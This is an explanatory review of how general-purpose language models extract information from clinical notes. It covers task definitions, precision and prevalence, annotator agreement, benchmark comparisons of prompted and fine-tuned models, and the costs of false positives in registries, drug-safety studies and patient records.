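# How reliably general-purpose language models extract information from clinical notes, and the false positives they produce

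## The task, the models and how false positives are counted

Clinical information extraction means turning free-text medical notes into structured data, such as a list of symptoms, a diagnosis code, or a yes or no in a research database. Much of what clinicians know about a patient is recorded only in prose. Diagnosis codes capture the side effects of cancer immunotherapy poorly, according to *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but doctors write in their notes why they stopped a drug. Psychiatry lacks biomarkers, so mood and behaviour are recorded mostly as narrative, according to *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026). Reading all these notes by hand is slow. The patients from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the *irAE-GPT* study had an average of 264 notes each.

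Hospitals and researchers now use general-purpose models to help read clinical notes. These are large language models trained on broad text and to follow instructions, with no extra training for medicine or the specific task. They usually find most of what a note contains, but they also assign labels that are missing from the reference labels, which are the human annotations researchers use to score a model's output. Each extra label is a false positive. The number of false positives and how much they matter depend heavily on what the model has to extract and how rare the finding is.

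### Forms of the task

Here is an invented note, much shorter than a real one:

> Follow-up visit. Denies chest pain. Depression ten years ago, resolved. Mother has type 2 diabetes. Takes baclofen 10 mg three times daily. Started amoxicillin on Monday for a tooth abscess. Itchy rash on both arms since Wednesday, probably from the amoxicillin.

The simplest task is named entity recognition, which means finding each stretch of text that names something medical and labelling it with a type, such as symptom, disease or drug. A correct answer includes chest pain, depression, type 2 diabetes, the tooth abscess and the rash because the note mentions all five, even though the patient currently has only two of them.

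Extracting conditions from a clinical note requires judging the assertion status of each mention, meaning whether the condition is present, denied, past, possible, hypothetical or someone else's. A widely used set of labels comes from a 2010 competition run by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), which gave research teams de-identified hospital notes to work on. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, a paper from the software vendor John Snow Labs, give counts for its six classes: 8,622 mentions present, 2,594 absent, 652 possible, 445 hypothetical, 148 conditional and 131 belonging to someone else. A program that labelled every mention present would therefore be wrong on 3,970 of 12,592, almost a third.

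The boundaries between the classes are unclear. Breathlessness on climbing stairs is "conditional" in this scheme, but the pain in a prescription for painkillers as needed is "hypothetical". Kocaman and colleagues merged those two classes when they tested large language models. None of the six classes covers past illness, so an annotator has to put the resolved depression in a class meant for something else. The vendor's software has a separate class for past conditions.

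Linking an event to its cause is harder still. In 2018 the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), the successor to i2b2, ran a competition on adverse drug events, which are injuries that result from treatment with a drug. Teams had to find mentions of drugs and conditions, link them when given the correct mentions, and then do both from raw text, where missing a mention also means missing its link. *GNTeam at 2018 n2c2* (2019) describes two of the labels, "Reason" and "ADE" (adverse drug event), as both marking conditions, signs and symptoms in the patient. The two labels differ in their relation to the drug. In the invented note, the abscess is the reason for the amoxicillin and the rash is the adverse event. A model that swapped them would produce a false record even if it found every relevant word.

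The note gives no reason for the baclofen, so the correct entry under "Reason" is a blank. Baclofen is a muscle relaxant that doctors often prescribe for spasticity (stiff, tight muscles). A reader with medical knowledge will guess that diagnosis, but it isn't in the note.

A researcher may need to know only whether a patient has a finding, not where it appears in the note. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) set up the task this way in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*. For each of 100 neurology notes, human annotators and models gave a yes or no on 17 categories such as weakness, pain and falls. Labelling a whole note is easier than marking the exact words of each mention, but one misread phrase anywhere in the note can turn a no into a yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assigned ataxia (loss of coordination) from "No ataxia", a psychiatric symptom from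 "Depression in past", and spasticity from "Baclofen prescribed".

The last form of the task is assigning codes, which means translating a finding into an entry in a standard catalogue such as ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. In the American version of ICD-10, for example, G35 stands for multiple sclerosis. The model has to choose the right standard term and then produce its identifier. Hier and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models interpreted a concept correctly but failed to retrieve its identifier, and they left codes out of their own test to measure only interpretation. Errors in assertion status carry over into codes. ICD-10 has different codes for having diabetes and for having a parent with it, so a model that misses the word "Mother" will give the patient the wrong code.

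Studies define the task differently, so the same output can be right in one and wrong in another. Frydman-Gani and colleagues counted explicit mentions of psychiatric concepts and did not resolve assertion status, so "depression" could be a correct label for the invented note under their rules, but it would be a false positive under those of Hier and colleagues. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, uses two scores for extraction. One gives credit for finding the right item, and the other, its main measure, also requires the right attributes. "Chest pain: present" earns credit only on the looser score.

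### Prompting, tuning and encoder models

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives instructions and the text, with no worked examples. Bejan and colleagues used a single prompt that listed all the side effects they were looking for, with synonyms for some of them (for neuropathy, "neurotox" and "neurotoxicity"). It told the model to answer yes or no for each side effect, and to answer yes only for events due to the patient's immunotherapy. Frydman-Gani and colleagues instead ran a separate prompt for every pair of document and concept, so that the model never had to choose from a list of more than a hundred concepts.

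Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples, typically two to ten, to the prompt without changing the weights the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues drew five examples at random for each dataset, while Frydman-Gani and colleagues drew up to five for each concept from the ten phrases that annotators had marked most often. Either method can be combined with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering.

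Task fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples of the extraction task it will perform. Someone has to label those examples. Frydman-Gani and colleagues trained on 1,477 annotated documents and held back another 165 to check progress. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs less computation. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices inserted into the model's layers.

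Medical tuning is further training on general medical text or questions, which often differ from clinical notes. According to Wu and colleagues, developers of medical models have relied mainly on biomedical literature rather than patient records, and some lean disproportionately on collections of medical questions. Journal abstracts contain few lines like "Denies chest pain", which are typical of clinical notes.

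Encoder models are an older and smaller type of language model. The best known is BERT, and BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are versions adapted to biomedical and clinical text. An encoder turns text into numerical representations and does not follow instructions, so it cannot label anything until someone adds an output layer and trains it on the task. Hier and colleagues did this with an encoder called BioClinical ModernBERT. Their added layer had 17 outputs, one for each category, and started from random values. They had only 80 notes for training in each round of testing. The encoder's macro-F1 score was 0.17, against 0.80 for GPT-5.2 with instructions alone. Hier and colleagues attribute the low score to the shortage of examples, and the comparison is a poor guide to what an encoder can do with thousands of labelled notes.

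Such scores apply to a particular model at a particular date, and published tests lag well behind new models. For example, the eleven models that Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested in an October 2026 paper include Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

### Counting hits and errors

Suppose a model labels 100 notes for two findings, one common and one rare, and a researcher compares its output with the reference labels. The counts in this invented example illustrate every commonly used measure.

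| Finding | Model yes, reference yes | Model yes, reference no | Model no, reference yes | Model no, reference no | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 36 | 4 | 4 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Ataxia | 4 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 40 | 10 | 5 | 145 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of assigned labels that are correct, which is 4 out of 10 for ataxia. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true labels that the model finds, here 4 out of 5. Specificity is the share of absent labels that the model leaves out, here 89 out of 95. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

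Macro-F1 summarizes several findings by taking the plain average of their separate F1 scores, here 0.72. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions and calculates a single score, here 0.84. The common finding dominates micro-F1, so the weak result on ataxia barely affects it. Micro-F1 alone can therefore obscure weak results on rare conditions, but macro-F1 can change a lot because of a handful of notes.

Specificity requires a count of the items that a model correctly left unmarked. This is simple when each note has 17 boxes to tick. It makes little sense when the task is to mark mentions, because there is no natural limit to the number of phrases the model could have marked and did not, so studies of that kind usually report only precision, recall and F1. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026), a test of field extraction from lung cancer pathology reports, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B produced 610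 correct values and 206 false ones and missed 42, giving a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.83. The F1 does not show that the model added a wrong value about five times as often as it left out a right one. High recall with low precision indicates over-assignment, the tendency to assign more labels than the reference supports.

Besides over-assignment, false positives can also come from category confusion, in which a model finds the right passage but assigns it the wrong clinical category. If a model labels the abscess as an adverse event, for example, the usual scoring counts the mistake twice, as a false positive for "ADE" and as a miss for "Reason".

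### Why rare findings have low precision

In the table, specificity is nearly the same for pain and ataxia, but precision is 0.90 for pain and 0.40 for ataxia because the two differ in prevalence, the share of notes in which the finding is truly present.

Let r be the recall, s the specificity and p the prevalence. Among N notes, p × N contain the finding, and the model labels r × p × N of them correctly. The other (1 − p) × N notes do not contain it, and the model wrongly labels a fraction 1 − s of those. Precision is the correct labels divided by all the labels, and N cancels:

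precision = (r × p) / (r × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

Precision falls as a finding becomes rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same, because there are fewer true cases to find and more notes to label wrongly. For example, a model might label 1,000 notes with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If 20% of the notes contain the finding, the model correctly labels 180 of the 200 true cases and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800, so its precision is 180 out of 220, or 0.82. If only 2% contain it, the model correctly labels 18 of the 20 true cases and wrongly labels 49 of the other 980, so its precision is 18 out of 67, or 0.27.

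With these values, wrong labels outnumber correct ones whenever the finding is present in fewer than about one note in 19. Better recall hardly helps, because even a model that found all 20 cases would have a precision of only 0.29. Getting precision back to 0.82 at a prevalence of 2% would require raising specificity from 0.95 to about 0.996. The same problem affects other medical tests. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* applies the same formula to the scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, where a recall and specificity of 0.99 each still give a precision of only about 0.67 at 2% prevalence. Bejan and colleagues had the same problem with immunotherapy side effects, where specificities of 0.92 to 0.97 went with precisions of about 0.41.

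False positives per note increase with the number of findings a model checks for. A model with a specificity of 0.95 on each of 17 absent categories will put an average of 0.85 false labels on a note. With 136 absent concepts, the number Frydman-Gani and colleagues had their clinicians annotate, the average would be nearly seven.

A published precision therefore holds only for a prevalence like that of the test set, and test sets often have a higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary records. For example, all 70 patients whom Bejan and colleagues studied at the University of California, San Francisco had at least one side effect, because the team had picked them from hospital admissions for side effects. Running the same model over every patient on a drug would require recalculating precision with the formula, using the published recall and specificity and the local prevalence. The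 result will be too high if specificity is lower in the new setting, as it may be at another clinic where notes are written differently.

Random sampling avoids the enrichment but leaves very few cases to count. At a prevalence of 2%, a sample of 500 patients contains about ten true cases, according to *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*. If the software finds nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.60 to nearly 1. Reviewers can find more true cases by checking more of the patients the software flagged, but then they have to correct the estimates for the oversampling.

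### How people make the reference labels

All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct. Some of those labels come from structured fields in the hospital record, as in part of the BRIDGE benchmark, but most come from people who read the notes. The study by Hier and colleagues is a fairly typical example, described in unusual detail. After joint training sessions, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each labelled all 100 notes independently, using written definitions. They disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 yes-or-no decisions each had made, about one in ten. The neurologist then reviewed and settled each disagreement, a step known as adjudication. The final label matched the student's 72 times and the neurologist's original label 93 times. Hier and colleagues concede that an independent committee would have been better.

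When a finding is rare, two annotators who almost always answer no will almost always agree, so raw agreement makes them look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

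Hier and colleagues report that the student and the neurologist had an agreement of 0.97 on falls and 0.94 on hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes). The student found falls in 11 notes and the neurologist in 10, so chance agreement is 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90, or about 0.81, and kappa is 0.84. The student found hyperreflexia in one note and the neurologist in five, so chance agreement is 0.941 and kappa is −0.02. Those six yes answers were all on different notes. GPT-5.2 found hyperreflexia in six notes, and its kappa was 0.90 against the neurologist and −0.02 against the student, so a model's score on a finding like this depends mostly on whose reading is the reference.

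In the study by Frydman-Gani and colleagues, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist annotated the notes, then revised the test set together until no discrepancies remained. For Bejan and colleagues, clinical staff reviewed charts over several years, weighing the timing of symptoms and the laboratory results, and an experienced physician decided the difficult cases. Most immunotherapy side effects have no definitive test, so the yes-or-no labels in that study simplify judgements that were matters of degree. Annotators also miss things, so some apparent false positives turn out to be correct on a second reading.

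### Who bears the cost

In a disease registry, false positives inflate the count. With the recall and specificity from the worked example, a registry that accepted the model's labels without checking them would record a condition in 67 of 1,000 patients when 20 have it. For a finding present in 200 patients, it would record 220, an error that many users could tolerate. If the registry's staff check every chart flagged for the rarer condition, they will read 67 charts to find 18 cases. If they don't, nearly three in four of the patients a researcher later recruits from the registry for that condition will lack it.

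In a drug safety study, random false positives tend to hide a real danger. If a drug doubled the risk of some event from 2% to 4%, the same model would label 6.7% of the untreated patients and 8.4% of the treated ones as having had the event, and the doubling would look like an increase of about a quarter. Epidemiologists have methods to correct for such errors. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, a study of hepatitis C at an urban health centre, validated the recorded diagnoses in a subgroup of 418 patients and simulated how the mistakes affect the relative risk. The correction is harder if errors are more common in one group than the other. Notes on immunotherapy patients often mention side effects as possible risks of the treatment, and a model that mistakes a warning for an event will produce more false positives among the treated than among the untreated, making the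 drug look more dangerous than it is.

A false entry in a patient's chart can harm that patient. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports findings by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England that AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded speech, are already putting such errors into British records. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case closer to extraction. A healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening because his record contained a false summary generated by Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and summaries for incoming documents. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and chest pain from likely heart disease, around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. It also gave the address of a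 "Health Hospital" in "Health City", so the tool had invented details rather than just misread a phrase.

Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, called it a one-off human error and stressed that a person reviews every document before filing. By his account, the reviewer noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

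## Benchmarks: prompted general models against trained ones

Instead of using a general-purpose model, a hospital that wants fewer false entries can pay people to label some of its notes and train a model on them. Researchers compare the two approaches on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with reference labels. The trained model usually does better if it was trained on several hundred labelled documents from the same hospital. If it was trained on only a few dozen, or if the training and test notes come from different kinds of doctor, a general-purpose model often does as well or better.

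### The claim from 2022

Until 2022, researchers working on clinical text mostly used models trained on clinical text. Attempts to extract biomedical information with GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had done poorly by comparison. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) argued that a general model could extract clinical information. They tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and a related editing model on five tasks: expanding abbreviations, finding the treatments in abstracts of clinical trials, working out what a pronoun refers to, listing drugs with their status (active, discontinued or neither), and linking each drug to details such as its dose and the reason for it.

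The tests were small because the team had to label new data. The agreements that govern many collections of notes, including i2b2's, forbid researchers to send the text to an outside company, and OpenAI's models run on OpenAI's servers. Two members of the team therefore labelled 105 snippets for each of three tasks, taken from a public collection from four hospitals in Minnesota, and used five per task to write the prompt.

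When asked to list the drugs in a snippet, with no worked example in the prompt, InstructGPT had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.83. ScispaCy, an off-the-shelf library for biomedical text, had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.67. Adding one worked example raised InstructGPT's recall to 0.90 and its precision to 0.92. Without the example, its false positives included procedures.

For the drug details, the team also trained an encoder, PubMedBERT, on ten notes containing 154 mentions of drugs, from a different collection than the test snippets. InstructGPT was far better at finding how often a patient takes a drug (F1 of 0.87 against 0.41 for whole phrases) and slightly better on drug names (0.75 against 0.73). It was slightly worse on the reason for the drug (0.21 against 0.22) and on duration (0.25 against 0.30), two categories on which human annotators also disagree a lot. The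 encoder had plenty of training data only for the trial abstracts, with 4,800 labelled examples. On that task it beat InstructGPT at marking the exact words (F1 of 0.69 against 0.61), although InstructGPT was much better at listing the distinct treatments that each trial compared. InstructGPT's advantage on clinical notes was therefore over an encoder trained on very little data.

Agrawal and colleagues also described an early case of over-assignment. They first asked for active and discontinued drugs in two separate prompts, each ending with "if any". When a snippet contained two active drugs and no discontinued one, the model usually answered the prompt for discontinued drugs with one or more of the active drugs. They avoided this by asking for every drug together with its status, so the model was no longer asked separately about a category that might be empty. They also suggested asking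 first whether the note mentions any such item, and only then asking for a list. Their test could not show how often the problem arises in ordinary notes, because they chose snippets with many changes of treatment.

### Ninety-five models on 87 tasks

Wu and colleagues ran 95 models on the BRIDGE benchmark, which has 87 tasks and 138,472 test items in nine languages, and ran each test with three kinds of prompt. With zero-shot prompts, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored highest, with 44.8 points out of 100, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with 44.2 each. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

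The BRIDGE score of 44.8 is not directly comparable with a medical exam score. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) compares it with the score of about 92 that top models reach on medical exams, and Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison for DeepSeek-R1. An exam score is the share of questions answered correctly. The BRIDGE score averages accuracy for some tasks, F1 for others, and ROUGE for summaries and answers to questions. ROUGE measures how much wording the output shares with a reference text, so a correct summary in different words gets a low score. The results by type of task are more informative than the average.

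| Type of task | Main measure | Best zero-shot score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Classifying a text | Accuracy | 70.9 | gpt-oss-120B |
| Named entity recognition | F1 | 49.4 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Judging whether two texts mean the same | Accuracy | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B |
| Summarizing | ROUGE | 34.7 | Gemma-2-27B |
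| Extracting events with their attributes | F1 | 31.8 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Answering questions | ROUGE | 18.4 | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
| Assigning standard codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

The models did best when they could choose from a short list of answers. They scored much lower on named entity recognition, and lower still on event extraction, which also requires attributes such as timing or severity. They did worst on codes, where scores stayed around 15 even with examples in the prompt.

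The extraction scores also depend on formatting. Wu and colleagues scored an answer as empty if it did not follow the required layout, so every item the model should have extracted counted as missed.

With five worked examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved on their zero-shot scores, 64 of them by more than 20%. Gemini-1.5-Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score on the benchmark. Scores rose a lot on named entity recognition and event extraction, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the examples clarifying the task definitions. That is plausible, since the instruction "extract symptoms" doesn't specify whether to include symptoms the patient denies or whether "severe" is part of the phrase.

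Chain-of-thought prompting rarely helped: only 11 models improved, all slightly, and the best score fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models lack the medical knowledge to reason correctly over several steps and have more chances to invent things along the way. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, still ranked near the top, so the weak results apply more to the instruction to reason step by step than to reasoning itself.

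BRIDGE ranks prompted models against each other. Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune any models on the tasks, so the ranking does not show how well a trained model would perform on them.

### Medical tuning compared with task fine-tuning

It seems natural to expect a model with extra medical training to read clinical notes better than a general one. In BRIDGE, most did not. Wu and colleagues compared several medical models with general models of the same family and size:

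| Medical model | Zero-shot score | General model | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | Gemma-3-27B | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama-3.1-70B | 39.1 |
| MeLLaMA-70B | 32.3 | Llama-3.1-70B | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 |

MedGemma's lead could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the model did poorly on discharge notes in a separate test. The two 70B medical models are built on older versions of Llama than the general model they are compared with, which partly explains their lower scores. The last row is a fairer comparison because both models share the same base, and there the medically tuned model scored almost nine points lower.

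Some of that loss seems to come from badly formatted answers rather than poor medical understanding. Several medical models often failed to answer in the required format. They also gained the most from examples, which show the format as well as the task. With five examples, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. Tuning a model on a narrow set of medical questions may weaken its ability to follow other instructions.

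Task fine-tuning has a much larger effect than further training on clinical text. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1-8B with GatorTronLlama, the same model after further training on more than 100 billion words of clinical text from the University of Florida's hospitals. Both models were then fine-tuned on each of five labelled datasets. The average F1 for finding medical concepts was 0.8964 for the general model and 0.8981 for the medical one. For linking concepts to each other, it was 0.8942 and 0.8978. The medical model led by 0.0012 on the dataset of University of Florida notes, where it should have had its greatest advantage.

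Without task fine-tuning, the same medical model had an average F1 of only 0.02 for finding concepts. Although it had been trained on a hundred billion words of clinical prose, it had not learned to answer an extraction prompt in the expected form. Under the strict scoring, a phrase counted only if its type, first word and last word all matched.

Task fine-tuning transfers poorly to new tasks, however. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTronLlama on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, its average F1 for finding concepts was 0.36. Further training on five samples from the fourth dataset raised that to 0.74, and twenty samples raised it to 0.78. With about a fifth of the new dataset's training data, the models came within 0.005 of the F1 of a model trained on all of it. Each dataset has its own concepts and its own rules for where a phrase begins and ends, and a model has to learn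 them from that dataset. Frydman-Gani and colleagues also found that task fine-tuning improved results on psychiatric concepts.

The two kinds of training therefore solve different problems. A hospital with labelled notes gains little by starting with a medical model. A hospital without them that plans to rely on prompts has no good reason, on this evidence, to prefer a medical model to a recent general one.

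### What changes when both models are trained

A hospital that labels its notes can use them to fine-tune either a small encoder or a large general model. Hu, Zuo and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024, published in a medical informatics journal in 2026), using 1,588 notes that they labelled from four sources. They marked four kinds of entity (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 kinds of modifier, such as negation, certainty and dosage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of several sizes and two BERT encoders, one to find entities and one to link them to their modifiers.

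Most of the training notes came from UT Physicians, a medical practice in Texas. The others came from MTSamples, a public collection of sample reports, and MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. The team kept the fourth source, hospital notes from i2b2, out of training to test how well the models transfer. The F1 scores below count only exact matches as correct.

| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | Entities, Llama-3-70B | Entities, BERT | Modifiers, Llama-3-70B | Modifiers, BERT |
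|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.744 | 0.703 |

With more than a thousand training notes from the same practice, the encoder was almost as good as Llama, a model hundreds of times its size. Llama's lead on entity extraction grew from about one point on that practice's notes to more than seven on notes from unseen hospitals. Both models were less accurate at the new hospitals, and the encoder's accuracy fell twice as much as Llama's.

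On the i2b2 notes, Llama-3-70B took 35.7 seconds per note on two high-end graphics processors, while BERT took 1.6 seconds on one. A million notes would take about 413 days with Llama-3-70B and 19 days with BERT on the same equipment. Llama-3-8B is a reasonable compromise. It took 6.7 seconds per note, and its F1 for entities on the unseen hospitals was 0.852, about two points below the larger model and five above BERT. It also took the least processor time to train, at 39 hours against 97 for BERT and 274 for Llama-3-70B. BERT took longer than Llama-3-8B because it needed twenty passes through the training data, while the Llama models needed two.

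Hu and colleagues recommend BERT where a hospital has plenty of labelled notes, and a large model where it has few. They did not test any model with prompts alone, so their scores do not apply to a general-purpose model used without further training. The 70B models missed fewer entities than the smaller Llama models but produced slightly more false positives, meaning entities absent from the reference labels. BERT missed more entities and produced more false positives than the Llama models, although it was better at finding exactly where a phrase begins and ends. The team also checked 40 sentences from each source by hand and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%, with models marking entities that the annotators had overlooked.

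### Prompted and trained models on the same documents

*Prompt, Plan, Extract* directly compares prompting with training on lung cancer pathology reports. A team at the University of Florida wanted to fill in 13 fields of the kind cancer registries record, such as tumour size, stage and the number of lymph nodes examined. Annotators labelled 286 reports, and the team used about 200 of them to fine-tune GatorTron, an encoder already tuned for medical text, first to find the relevant phrases and then to link them. They tested it on 53 other reports.

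The five general-purpose models received no examples. Each used the same prompts to work through four steps, splitting the report into sections, noting hints such as whether there was more than one tumour, extracting the fields from each section, and merging the results into a single record. The prompts included an instruction to return null for any value missing from the report.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | False positives | Misses |
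|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, task fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 38 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, zero-shot | 0.843 | 0.949 | 0.893 | 115 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, zero-shot | 0.820 | 0.957 | 0.883 | 137 | 28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.804 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 152 | 30 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, zero-shot | 0.760 | 0.924 | 0.834 | 189 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-27B, zero-shot | 0.748 | 0.936 | 0.831 | 206 | 42 |

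The best prompted model, GPT-OSS-20B, came within seven points of the trained system on F1. Its precision was ten points lower and its recall about three points lower. The trained system added 0.7 false values per report, compared with 2.2 for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.9 for Gemma-3-27B. All five prompted models produced roughly three and a half to five times as many false positives as misses. The 120B version of GPT-OSS did worse than the 20B version.

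The Florida team attributes part of this to the reference labels. Annotators often skipped negative findings, such as a statement that the pathologist had seen no invasion of the pleura, the membrane around the lung. A model trained on their labels learns to skip these findings too, so it gets higher precision than a prompted model that correctly reports them and is marked wrong. This advantage doesn't come from reading reports better, and it inflates the trained model's lead in any benchmark whose annotators had consistent habits.

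Negative findings that annotators left blank can't account for all the false positives, though, because the team had already allowed for them in the scoring. If the annotators left the pleural invasion field blank and a model gave a valid negative answer, the answer did not count against it. The same rule covered invasion of blood or lymph vessels and the lymph node counts. The prompted models still had F1 scores of only 0.31 to 0.35 on pleural invasion with near-perfect recall, which works out to roughly four unmatched values for every matched one. Gemma also did poorly on tumour size (F1 of 0.69, against 0.93 for the trained system) and tumour site (0.76 against 1.00), which have no negative finding for an annotator to skip.

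Prompted models did as well as the trained system on some fields. Granite, the smallest of the five, scored an F1 of 0.994 on pathologic stage, against 0.970 for the trained system, and Llama matched the trained system's 0.991 on tumour type. A hospital that cares mainly about those two fields could reasonably skip labelling training data. The test covers only 53 reports from one hospital system, so a difference of two or three points on a single field may come from one or two reports.

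Results in other languages are similar, with some differences in the type of error. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings*, Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2025) compared models on DRAGON, a benchmark of 28 tasks on Dutch medical reports. A trained encoder had a higher average score than Llama-3.3-70B zero-shot, 0.819 against 0.760, but Llama did better on 14 tasks and the encoder on 11. Named entity recognition lowered Llama's average. None of the nine models they tested exceeded an F1 of 0.47 on it, partly because the benchmark requires a label for every word, a format that suits encoders.

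In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned encoder with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter general model, in a German emergency department. The encoder reached an F1 of 0.84 for symptoms, and Mistral-Nemo reached 0.45. Mistral-Nemo was labelled "zero-shot", but its prompt included a few examples. Its main fault was missing symptoms, with a recall of 0.35 and a precision of 0.61, so false positives are not always a prompted model's main error.

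### How many labelled notes it takes to beat a prompt

The amount of labelling needed depends on the task and on the prompted model. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, measured it for one question, whether an epilepsy patient had been free of seizures since the last visit or in the past year, whichever was more recent. They used 1,000 notes written by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania, each labelled by three people. They set 300 aside for testing and fine-tuned a clinical version of BERT on growing portions of the other 700.

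The prompted model was Llama 2 13B, which is now several generations old. Its accuracy with the best prompt was 74%, against 84% for BERT trained on all 700 notes. BERT did worse than Llama with 140 or fewer training notes, and was not significantly better until it had 420. Three people read each note, so 420 notes required 1,260 readings for one yes-or-no question about one disease.

A stronger general model would presumably raise the threshold, because BERT would have to perform better to match it. If the answer depended less on dates and more on plain statements, the threshold could rise or fall, because the task would be easier for both models. The figure of 420 is best taken as a sign that labelling a few dozen notes for an encoder may leave a hospital worse off than writing a good prompt. But the prompt has to be good. Three of the four zero-shot prompts that Ojemann and colleagues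 tried were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

The advantage of training also shrank on notes by doctors other than the epilepsy specialists. On 100 notes by other neurologists, Llama kept an accuracy of 76% while BERT fell to 67%. On 100 notes by doctors outside neurology, both did poorly, and the difference between Llama (49%) and BERT (52%) was not significant. A hospital that trains a model on notes from one clinic may lose most of the benefit when it uses the model in another.

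Ojemann and colleagues also checked whether the lower accuracy would have changed a published result. In an earlier study, they had used the trained BERT on 84,675 notes to find which groups of patients were more likely to keep having seizures. Repeating the analysis with Llama's labels reproduced 10 of the 11 significant findings, and the only discrepancies concerned female patients. Comparisons between large groups can still hold despite a fair number of wrong labels if the errors are spread evenly across the groups.

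Researchers can also combine the two methods by having a general model label notes and training an encoder on the results. Agrawal and colleagues did this with abbreviations, and the encoder was more accurate than the general model (0.90 against 0.86). They could then run it on intensive care notes that they were not allowed to send to OpenAI. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision* (2024) used labels from Llama 2 plus 50 notes that people had labelled, and the resulting encoder came within 2.2 to 6.1% of one trained entirely on human labels. An encoder trained this way can reproduce the general model's false positives, and adding human-labelled notes is one way to correct them.

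### What an average leaves out about false positives

Two models with the same F1 can suit different purposes. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce a chart review of comorbidities in 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, had an average recall of 0.97 and an average precision of 0.4, which give an F1 of about 0.57. A model with those two figures reversed would have the same F1. About six in ten of the illnesses the first model assigned would be false, while the second would rarely assign a false illness but would miss most of the real ones. The first model might suit a team that has people check every label, but not one that loads the labels straight into a database.

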